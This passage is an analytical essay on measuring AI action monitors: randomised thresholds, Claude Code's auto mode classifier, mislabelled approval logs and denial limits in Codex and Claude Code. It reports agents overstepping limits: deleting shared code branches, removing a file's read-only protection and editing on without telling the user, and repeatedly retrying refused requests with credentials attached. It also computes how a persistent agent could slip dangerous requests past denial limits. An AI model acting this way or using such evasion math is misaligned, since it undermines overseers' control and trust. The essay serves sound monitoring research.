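| +10% | 19.9 million | 8.9 million |
| +20% | 15.2 million | 790,000 |
| +50% | 3.5 million | 2 |
| +100% | 106,000 | fewer than 1 |
| +200% | 33 | fewer than 1 |

Narrow noise disturbs the service less, but with σ = 0.1 even 22 million pages are useless for judging a 50% increase.

The researchers extended the range by using the fact that users see the ads but not the reserve, so any multiplier that produced the same page would have produced the same clicks. They therefore based the weights on the probability of each arrangement of ads instead of the probability of the exact multiplier. For example, a page with no eligible ads would have looked the same under any reserve, so it gets a weight of 1. The new weights made the second kind of uncertainty much smaller with the same data.

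### Reactions that take weeks

A user decides immediately whether to click an ad, and the log records the decision, but other reactions take longer. According to Bottou, a search engine that raises its reserve loses revenue in the short term because it shows fewer ads. Users who then see more relevant ads may click more often later. Advertisers will also revise their bids, up or down, because they receive fewer clicks but from more interested users. The most active advertisers changed their bids every 15 minutes, while others left theirs unchanged for long periods. Changes in user satisfaction took a few weeks to become measurable.

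Running the Bing experiment for longer would not have captured these reactions, because every page had its own multiplier. A user might get a high reserve on one page and a low one on the next, and no advertiser faced a consistently higher reserve. The researchers chose this design to isolate the immediate effect. They advise engineers to use other measures, such as human ratings of ad relevance, to watch for signs of trouble.

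To measure slower reactions, an experimenter must keep the same people on the same setting. Sahni and Zhang (2020) analyzed an experiment on 3.3 million users in which a search engine made ads less prominent for one group and left them unchanged for another. Users preferred the version with more prominent ads, which shows the risk of assuming how people will react in the long run.

Advertisers are harder to divide into groups, because ads from both groups would compete for space on the same page. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) describes an experiment in which Yahoo divided search terms instead. In 2008, Yahoo set new minimum prices, mostly higher, for about 439,000 search terms and left another 23,000 at the old minimum of 10 cents a click. The paper compares the 30 days before the change with 30 days after it, leaving out the several weeks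 when Yahoo was phasing in the new prices. Adjusted for changes in search volume, revenue rose by 2.7%. It fell by 9.2% for terms whose theoretically best minimum price was below 20 cents, and rose by 3.8% for the rest.

This result includes some of the advertisers' reactions, but an advertiser who bids on many terms can move money from one group to the other, which makes the comparison less reliable.

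### Predicting the slow reaction

Bottou and colleagues propose a way to predict how advertisers will respond without waiting for them to do so. The method assumes that the market is in equilibrium, meaning that no advertiser could do better by changing its own bid. Suppose a slightly higher bid would bring an advertiser ten more clicks and cost $5 more. If the current bid is the best one, a click must be worth about 50 cents to that advertiser. If it were worth more, the advertiser would already have raised the bid.

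Bing can't change advertisers' bids to measure these quantities, but it can randomly scale the click probabilities that it multiplies by the bids, with a correction to the prices it charges. From the log, the analyst estimates what a click is worth to each advertiser, and then how far each would move its bid after a tiny change in the reserve. Each bid affects the others, so the analyst has to solve for all of them together. The total effect is:

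total effect = direct effect + the sum, over all advertisers, of (change in bid × effect of that bid)

Suppose a 1% higher reserve cuts revenue by 0.2% directly, but leads advertisers to raise their bids enough to add 0.3%. Revenue would rise by 0.1% in the long run, although a page-by-page experiment would show a loss.

The prediction depends on advertisers pursuing profit, knowing roughly what their bids bring them, and having had time to find their best bids. It covers only small changes, made slowly enough that the market stays in equilibrium. It leaves out advertisers who don't bid now but might later, and it can fail for those who can't find any profitable bid. Bottou and colleagues defend it as reasonable for active advertisers, who have probably tried small changes already, but they report no test of it on Bing's traffic.

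Later work supports using small variations but casts some doubt on the assumption that advertisers simply seek profit. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) shows that paying half of a market's suppliers slightly more and the other half slightly less reveals the effect of a small price change while barely changing the market as a whole. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) also relies on small individual price changes, and argues that wide swings in price would harm customer experience too much. However, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* found evidence that advertisers need a minimum number of views for their campaigns. An advertiser short of views might raise its bid where simple profit-seeking would predict a cut.

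People may also respond differently to large changes because they notice them. Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Raised Ad Prices, Court Orders More Transparency* reports that a federal judge found that Google raised ad prices by 5% to 15% at a time and that advertisers couldn't distinguish the increases from normal fluctuations. Their response to these increases would be a poor guide to how they would respond if prices suddenly doubled.

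### Small variations around a monitor's threshold

The developers of an AI monitor could vary its threshold in the same way. Suppose the monitor blocks actions that score above 50, and the software multiplies that threshold by noise with σ = 0.1. An action scoring 55 then goes through 16% of the time, one scoring 62 goes through 1.4% of the time, and one scoring 80 goes through about once in a million times. The monitor also blocks 16% of actions scoring 45, which it would normally allow. The developers learn about borderline actions while the monitor still blocks nearly everything with a high score. They would still have to exempt irreversible actions from the noise, since a disastrous action may score 55.

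Varying the threshold at random also eases the problem of long agent sessions, where separate random decisions produced enormous weights. If the software draws one multiplier for the whole session, the session needs only one weight, however many actions it contains. The log then includes the agent's reactions to being blocked, but not the reactions of people, who may spend weeks rewriting their instructions or turn the monitor off. To measure people's reactions, the developers could give each customer a slightly different threshold and keep it fixed for months.

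Such a log is good evidence for moving the threshold from 50 to 55, but not for moving it to 80. Suppose moving it to 55 would let through one more harmful action a month. Extrapolating in a straight line gives six more a month at 80, but the true number is likely to be larger because a good monitor gives most harmful actions high scores.

Developers who want a much looser threshold can approach it in steps, using the results of each experiment to choose the next setting. When they compare settings, they should favor the one with the best guaranteed result after allowing for both kinds of uncertainty, because the setting with the highest estimate may be one that the random variation rarely reached.

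## Claude Code auto mode: when approval is taken as proof of safety

Stripe and Bing had to run experiments to get the outcomes their logs lacked. A coding agent's log often includes a person's yes or no before a risky action, but those answers can be misleading as labels of which actions were harmful. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and they approved nearly everything. When Anthropic paid testers to work through similar prompts, the testers also approved most of the dangerous commands planted among them.

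In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. This classifier is a monitor that outputs a decision instead of a score. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design and reports the first accuracy figures. Auto mode was optional then, but it is now the default starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

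### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. The agent can freely read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project folder because developers can usually undo those edits with version control. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including web requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the computer, such as "delete this folder").

The review begins with a fast filter, a language model that answers only yes or no and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning step by step before deciding. The filter has no numerical threshold to adjust, but the instruction to err on the side of blocking has the same effect as a low threshold. The second check then removes most of the false alarms.

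The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain an attacker's hidden instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

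### Fifty-two real mistakes

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday use of Claude Code. The second was 52 real cases of "overeager" behavior, where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. Examples of this behavior in the company's incident log include deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction. The third was 1,000 invented attempts to send private data outside the company.

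| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check clears about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had caught. (No whole number of misses in 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure is probably an average over repeated runs.)

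The 17% miss rate represents about 9 misses in 52 dangerous actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. Narrowing that interval to 3 percentage points either side would take about 600 cases. The miss rate for data theft has a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but only because engineers can write as many test cases as they like. Real cases are harder to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to notice and label it.

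Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that everybody overlooked, and these may well be harder for a classifier to recognize too.

Anthropic's engineers also used the same 52 cases to design the system. They tuned the fast filter to catch more of these cases than the reasoning check does, and they chose what the classifier should read partly by comparing how well it did on them with different inputs. The measured accuracy is therefore probably too high.

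Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this kind of bias in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, using the records of 44,503 people who had answered a depression questionnaire and been interviewed for a diagnosis. They repeatedly drew small random samples, chose the cut-off score that worked best in each, and compared its apparent accuracy with the accuracy of the best cut-off for the full group. In samples of 100 people, the share of depression cases that the test seemed to catch was too high by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 points in samples of 500 and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. There was almost no bias when the cut-off was fixed in advance.

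About one person in ten had depression, so a sample of 500 contains around 50 cases, similar to the number in Anthropic's set. A bias of two points would matter little beside an interval 22 points wide. But a questionnaire has only a few dozen possible cut-offs, whereas engineers can reword a classifier's instructions in far more ways, so they can fit the instructions more closely to the test cases.

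Anthropic avoided this problem in part of a later test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure combines the unseen attacks with the shared ones. If the classifier had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks, it would now miss about 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 7.8% of them. That improvement would be nearly as large as the reported one.

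In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded, from what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence", that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do so. Under the current rules, a user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous to lift such a block, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite, and the approval normally covers only one action.

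### What people miss at the prompt

Five months after the first figures, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an experiment with human reviewers. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

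The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
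| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 4% of the commands that testers denied and 12% of those they approved, so the commands that testers overlooked were also harder for the classifier to catch. If Anthropic had tested auto mode only on the commands that testers denied, it would have measured a miss rate of 4% instead of the true 11%. The 52 overeager actions came partly from employees' denials, so the 17% miss rate measured on them could be too low for the same reason. The error may differ in size, because some of the 52 were flagged later and the employees knew the systems they were working on.

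A person and the classifier both judged every command, so the comparison is fair even if some commands were easier than others. But it doesn't show how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many different dangerous commands it used. If it used only a few, the classifier mostly judged the same cases repeatedly, and the 89% is less certain than 1,053 trials would suggest. The testers also had no code or data of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful at work than the testers were.

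People paid less attention as a session went on. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, and points out that they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The approval rate by itself is weak evidence of this. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of prompts. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right answer was known.

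Developers' own accounts support this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Approving without close review was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This gap remained when the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly.

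Some actions in a log ran without any human judging them. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An analyst who knows only that an action ran can't tell whether anyone looked at it.

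### A log with the wrong labels

Suppose a log contains 10,000 permission prompts, and 10 of the actions are dangerous. If people stop 13.6% of dangerous actions, they will stop about one of the ten and approve the other nine. An analyst who treats approval as proof of safety will record those nine as harmless.

The analyst now backtests a good classifier, which blocks nine of the ten dangerous actions and 40 (0.4%) of the 9,990 harmless ones. Of the nine dangerous actions it blocks, people had approved eight and stopped one. According to the labels, 48 of its 49 blocks are false alarms, so its precision seems to be 2%. Its true precision is 18% (9/49). Its miss rate seems to be zero because it caught the only dangerous action the analyst knows about.

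These errors affect the choice of threshold most at the highest scores. Suppose a monitor gives each action a score from 0 to 100:

| Score | Harmless | Dangerous | Dangerous but approved | Apparent false alarms if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 70–89 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 50–69 | 26 | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| Below 50 | 9,950 | 1 | 1 | 9,951 |

If the developer considers one missed dangerous action as bad as 20 false alarms, they can score each threshold by adding its false alarms to 20 times its misses, with lower scores being better. With correct labels, the scores are 4 + 20 × 4 = 84 for a threshold of 90, 14 + 20 × 2 = 54 for 70, and 40 + 20 × 1 = 60 for 50. The best of the three thresholds is 70, which misses two dangerous actions.

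With the labels from the log, all three thresholds catch the only known dangerous action, so the developer compares them only by their apparent false alarms (9, 21 and 48). The developer therefore chooses 90, which lets through four dangerous actions instead of two. The backtest does not reveal this, because it shows no misses at any of the three thresholds.

The result could easily be worse, because there is a 23% chance that people would approve all ten dangerous actions. The log would then contain no known harm, so having no monitor would look like the best choice. A longer log would make this less likely, but it would contain the same proportion of wrong labels.

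Training a new monitor on these labels would do further damage. In the top band, six in ten actions are dangerous, but nine in ten are labeled harmless, so the new monitor would learn to give lower scores to the actions that the old one had correctly scored as most suspicious. It would also learn to treat dangerous actions as especially acceptable late in long sessions, where people approve about 95% of them.

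Wrong labels can also distort a published false positive rate. Auto mode's rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions corresponds to 40 blocks. If Anthropic counted every block as a mistake, but a few of the blocked actions were dangerous, the true rate is slightly lower than 0.4%.

### Labels that do not depend on approval

Weighting the log, as Stripe does, would still make the classifier look better than it is. If people stop 17% of dangerous actions early in a session, each one they stop would count as about six, and late in a session each would count as twenty. But Stripe chooses at random which payments to let through, whereas people notice some kinds of danger more readily than others. The commands that testers stopped were also easier for auto mode to catch, so they don't represent the ones testers missed.

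Denials are also poor evidence of danger. At the usual approval rate of 97%, users would deny 300 of 10,000 prompts, but the example contains only ten dangerous actions. In the survey of 203 developers, 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

Past decisions are more useful for predicting what a user will want than for judging whether an action is safe. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues built an assistant that predicts whether a person will let an agent share a piece of personal data, and it was right 85.1% of the time. This is a sensible use of past answers because people are entitled to decide who receives their data, although the researchers found that participants often allowed more access than they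 should have. Whether a command will destroy a database doesn't depend on the user's preferences, and an assistant that perfectly imitated the testers in Anthropic's experiment would approve 86% of the dangerous commands.

Researchers can avoid relying on approvals by defining violations in advance. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance work, such as canceling old computing jobs, and specified what the agent was allowed to touch for each one. For instance, an agent asked to cancel a user's job for ticket 4812 must not touch the job for ticket 4819. A Claude model applied these rules to the agent's actions, and a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases.

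The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them broke the rules. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Of these misses, 51 were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the file that listed them. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 violations it reviewed (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 permitted actions it reviewed.

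Ji and colleagues warn that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately made the requests ambiguous and placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases arose in ordinary work. The test ran in April 2026, and Anthropic has since replaced the model behind the classifier. The classifier never judged the 51 file edits, so an analyst who looks only at actions it has judged will miss these violations, and making it stricter would not stop any of them.

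For a log of real work, the best remedy is to have experts judge a selection of actions without knowing how the user responded. In the example of 10,000 prompts, they could review all 49 actions that the classifier blocked in a few hours. They would find nine dangerous ones, which would correct most of the wrong labels. The tenth dangerous action is among the 9,951 that the classifier allowed, and a small random sample would probably miss it. Reviewers also get tired, so it would be wise to plant a few known dangerous actions among their cases and measure how many they catch.

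### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review, limited to accounts whose holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session for how explicitly the user had asked for the action and for the severity of any harm, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. Unrequested harm of level 7 or above occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode.

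These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags. Suppose manual and auto mode each had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm, and the system flagged all the harmful ones. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the share would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they are longer and contain more to flag, the share would be 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions.

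Users also chose between manual approval and auto mode. If they prefer manual approval for riskier work, manual approval will look worse than it is, just as a stricter threshold does when a company reserves it for live data. Auto mode could instead look worse than it is if people give it longer and more ambitious tasks. The controlled study has neither problem, because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands. To measure harm in real use equally well, Anthropic would have to assign the starting mode at random and count harm in a random sample of all sessions, including those that its safety system never flagged.

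Anthropic concludes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the planted commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation that none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions had succeeded under auto mode. The attempts were 72 scenarios tried ten times each. Even if those scenarios were typical of real attacks, zero successes in 72 would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new ones.

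Anthropic has been open about the classifier's limits. At launch, *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intention was ambiguous or the agent knew too little about its surroundings, and advised people to use auto mode in isolated environments. In the first evaluation, the company acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

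That recommendation depends on people paying more attention than the testers did. Seeing fewer prompts should help, but even early in a session the testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands. The survey of developers suggests that giving reviewers something concrete to check may also help. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. But the survey did not assign anyone to a way of working, so these developers may simply be more careful.

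## Limits on repeated denials in Codex and Claude Code

After a monitor blocks one of its actions, an agent usually keeps working. It may find a safer way to do the job, or it may try the same thing in another way. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both count these denials and interrupt the agent when it reaches a maximum, called a denial limit. Old logs recorded without blocking are a poor guide to setting this limit because they contain no attempts made after a denial.

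### How OpenAI's Auto-review works

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit the project and run commands, but can't use the internet. It needs permission for anything outside the sandbox. Previously, users had to approve each request themselves or switch the restrictions off. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends each request to a second AI agent. This reviewer reads the user's messages and the first agent's actions. Unlike auto mode's classifier, it also reads the first agent's visible updates and the results of its actions.

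*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued in a safer way after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three.

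Seven denials are too few to show how often agents recover, because four recoveries out of seven are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 18% to 90%. But Trębacz and colleagues add that, across OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials.

### The current limits

The Codex values come from OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, as of May 2026. The Claude Code values come from Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026 and have not changed since March.

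| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Second limit | 10 in the last 50 reviews | 20 in total |
| Period covered | One turn (the work done in reply to one message) | The whole session |
| At the limit | Codex ends the turn | Claude Code asks the user to approve actions |

In Codex, any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. In Claude Code, the count of total denials resets only after it reaches the limit of 20, and users can't change either limit.

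In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached a denial limit. Anthropic has since changed it to refuse the action and let the agent keep working, so the limit no longer stops these runs.

Both companies want the limit to stop an agent from retrying until a dangerous request is approved. In one test, OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of dangerous requests. If a reviewer with that denial rate makes independent mistakes, a persistent agent has a 26% chance of getting a dangerous request approved before three denials in a row stop it. An agent that makes a harmless request between attempts never reaches three in a row, so Codex ends the turn only after ten denials, and the agent's chance rises to 64%. With Claude Code's limit of 20 and an equally good reviewer, the chance would be 87%. These figures are probably too high for an agent that repeats itself, since a reviewer that has denied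 a request once is likely to deny a close copy.

### What happens after the first block

A log recorded without blocking flagged actions can't determine where to set a limit on repeated denials, as a hypothetical run shows. An agent has to fix a program whose tests fail because a software package is missing. It decides to download an install script from an unfamiliar website and run it, and the monitor flags the action.

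```
Run the tests (allowed)
└─ Download an install script and run it (flagged)
   ├─ Recorded only: script runs, tests pass          1 flag
   └─ Blocked
      ├─ Installs an approved package, tests pass     1 denial
      ├─ Stops and asks the user                      1 denial
      └─ Fetches the script with another command (blocked)
         ├─ Stops and asks the user                   2 denials
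         └─ Copies it from another site (blocked)     3 denials: stopped
```

If the monitor only recorded its verdicts, the log contains only the "recorded only" branch. A developer who backtests a limit of three on this log finds a single flag and concludes that the limit would not have affected the run. If the monitor had enforced its verdicts, the same run could have ended in any of the four branches below "recorded only".

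The log can also overstate the number of denials. An agent that nobody blocks might run the same script three times and leave three flags, when a single block would have made it switch to the approved package. Because the error can go in either direction, no fixed correction can convert flags into denials. Stripe's weights can't help either, because they require the monitor to have had some known chance of blocking the action, and in this log it had none.

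The log remains reliable up to the first flag, because the monitor has not affected the agent before then. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tests four coding agents with and without a gate that refuses forbidden web requests, and for this reason treats the counts from the two conditions as comparable only up to the first refused request.

Most agents in that test respected the gate. In one set of tasks, all 15 runs ended with the agent stopping and reporting the refusal. But in a task involving a destructive action, one agent sent seven requests, all refused, using four different types of web request and twice attaching login credentials. A limit of three denials in a row would have cut this short if the agent made no permitted request in between. Agents tried to cross the gate in only 5 of 90 steps, and all five attempts came from the OpenCode agent running a DeepSeek model, so the other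 agents' behavior would have been a poor basis for setting its limit.

A blocked agent can also get around the obstacle without adding to the count. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that was reorganizing a large program when its edit to a protected file failed. The agent correctly worked out that the file was read-only, removed the protection, repeated the edit and carried on through five more files without telling the user. The obstacle was a file setting, not an AI reviewer, but an agent could do the same after a denial in Codex, which doesn't review actions inside the sandbox. A count of denials would show one refusal followed by a successful recovery, so someone has to check what the agent did to know whether it continued by a safer route.

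The message the agent receives after a block probably matters too. Codex passes on the reviewer's reasons and tells the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround, but to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Claude Code gives a similar instruction, but in most sessions it now gives only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", instead of a written explanation. An agent given only the rule's name may need more attempts to find out what is allowed, so a change in the message's wording could make a limit on denials too strict even if the monitor's accuracy stays the same.

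### When false denials repeat

How a limit affects harmless work depends mainly on whether one false denial leads to another. In a session with 500 reviewed actions, all harmless, a monitor with auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% will wrongly deny two actions on average, and 87% of such sessions will contain at least one false denial. If a single denial ended the session, few long tasks would finish. Anthropic therefore lets the agent continue, so it usually has to retry only once after a false denial.

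If denials were independent, the chance that three particular actions in a row were all denied would be 0.004 × 0.004 × 0.004, or about one in 16 million. A 500-action session has 498 places where such a run could begin, so the limit would stop about one session in 31,000.

Real denials are unlikely to be independent, because the cause of the first is often still present when the agent tries again. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. For example, without information that a storage site belongs to the company, it may deny an upload there whichever command the agent uses.

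The agent's habits can have the same effect. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports 64 denials in seven weeks of ordinary research work, under fixed rules that kept a coding agent away from certain files and commands. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line and the software refused the whole line because of one command. Each refused line counts as one denial, and counts again if the agent resends it. If the agent had sent the commands separately, the software would have approved the harmless ones, and each approval would have reset a count of consecutive denials, so two agents doing identical work can be at very different distances from the limit.

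Now let each false denial be followed by another with probability one half. The session still has about two first denials, and each has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of growing into a run of three. That makes 0.5 such runs per session on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. The result is very sensitive to the chance of a repeat:

| Chance that a false denial is followed by another | Sessions stopped |
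|---|---|
| 0.4% (independent) | 0.003% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 70% | 62% |

The monitor makes first mistakes at the same rate in every row. A log recorded without blocking can supply that rate but not the chance of a repeat, so it can't distinguish a limit that stops almost nobody from one that stops most sessions. (If the 0.4% already included the repeats, first denials would be half as common, and the figure for a 50% chance would be 22%.)

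Stopping a run can waste all the work done so far. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under security policies, counted 73 interventions by AI providers' safety systems that ended a trial. Of these trials, 51 were failures on tasks that an agent could have completed within the rules. Some of those agents might have failed anyway, so the interventions caused at most 51 failures. The interventions were outright refusals, not denial limits, but an unattended agent that reaches a denial limit and has to wait for a person similarly loses its chance to finish.

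### A total that runs out on longer tasks

Claude Code's limit of 20 denials in total is harmless in short sessions, even though mistakes accumulate. With independent false denials at a rate of 0.4%, the chance of reaching it grows as follows:

| Reviewed actions | Expected false denials | Chance of reaching 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | practically zero |
| 2,500 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 3,500 | 14 | 8% |
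| 5,000 | 20 | 53% |
| 7,500 | 30 | 98% |

A developer who tested the limit on sessions of 500 actions would see no problem. If the agent then takes on tasks ten times as long, the limit will interrupt about half of them, although neither the monitor nor the agent has become worse. Sessions reach the limit sooner when denials repeat. With a 50% chance of a repeat, and a user who lets the agent resume after every three denials in a row, an average session would reach 20 denials after about 2,900 reviewed actions.

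Sessions are getting longer, partly because of auto mode. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, one engineer's agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. To reach 5,000 reviewed actions, that run would need one every five seconds, but a session kept open for a week could reach 5,000 at a much slower pace.

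Vorwerck also cites an analysis by the team at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, that found a denial in roughly 10% of the company's Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't hold up legitimate tasks. However, a monitor with a 0.4% false positive rate would produce the same 10% in sessions of about 26 reviewed actions, even if none of the actions were dangerous. The figure also doesn't show how many sessions had several denials or reached a limit. If Gusto's sessions became nine times as long and nothing else changed, about 61% would contain a denial.

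Codex's second limit counts only denials in the last 50 reviews, so it doesn't run out in this way. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, independent mistakes would practically never produce ten denials in 50 reviews, however long the turn lasts. The reviewer would have to deny about one request in five for this limit to have a better than even chance of stopping the agent within 50 reviews. But a persistent agent can stay under the limit if its denials are spread out. If the reviewer denies every tenth request, there are never more than five denials in the last 50 reviews and Codex continues indefinitely, while Claude Code would interrupt after 200 reviewed actions. A developer could use both kinds of limit and raise the cap on total denials as the number of reviewed actions grows.

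The sandbox also affects how quickly denials add up. In OpenAI's snapshot, only 7.2% of actions needed review, so 500 reviews would correspond to about 7,000 actions. OpenAI advises customers whose agents keep asking for routine permissions to widen the sandbox slightly, for instance by adding a folder the agent often uses. Fewer harmless requests then come between one denial and the next, so a count of consecutive denials may rise faster than before.

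### Friction on real traffic, safety on synthetic cases

OpenAI used real traffic to measure how often Auto-review denies requests that people would approve, and mainly synthetic cases, written for the test, to measure how often it catches dangerous ones. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved in March 2026. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct denials, since people also approve dangerous commands. Because the agents' requests had originally been granted, OpenAI could use the sample to measure first denials but not what would happen after them.

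On synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of requests caused by prompt injection (instructions an attacker has hidden in a file or web page). Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because dangerous ones are too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. If one reviewed request in 1,000 were dangerous, collecting 300 examples would take 300,000 reviews, or about four million actions at the snapshot's rate of review.

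Synthetic cases solve the shortage, and their labels don't depend on whether a tired user clicked "approve". But the results depend on which attacks the test writers include. The 99.3% covers attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer let additional cases through mostly because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That may well be right, but the result then depends on a judgment about which cases count as dangerous.

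An outside test suggests that attacks on a complete system can be harder to stop. Trajectory Labs, the company that ran the 72 hidden-instruction attacks on Claude Code for Anthropic, also tried them on Codex. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, 19.03% of attempts succeeded when Codex ran without restrictions and 5.83% succeeded under Auto-review. The success rate was therefore about 69% lower under Auto-review, a much smaller reduction than 99.3%. The two figures measure different things, because an attack that involves no request to leave the sandbox never reaches the reviewer. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, the browser tools in the test were not OpenAI's own, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

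OpenAI also tested Auto-review on whole recorded runs from the MonitoringBench benchmark, counting a run as caught if Auto-review would have denied any of its actions. Auto-review caught 96.1% of the runs. This is a sensible use of recorded runs, because catching a run takes only one denial and the recording is valid up to the first denial. But the agent may have done damage before then, and it may find another way to do the same thing after being denied.

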